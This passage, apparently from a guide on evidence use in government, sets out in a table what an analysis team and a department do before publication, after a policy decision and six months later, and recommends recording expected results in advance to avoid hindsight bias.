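| Before the department publishes | Checks the passages that use the figure, but doesn't comment on the policy | Sends those passages, with time for a reply |
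| After the decision | Asks what difference the figure made, and accepts "none" as an answer | Writes a few sentences on what changed and what else mattered |
| Six months later | Looks for misquotations, sends corrections and publishes the results of all its projects | Replaces any figure that has expired |

The department first writes a note of what it expects the result to be. This takes about five minutes and has to be done before officials see the result, because afterwards they may sincerely believe that they had expected it all along. If the decision is confidential, the department can keep the note private until it has announced the policy.
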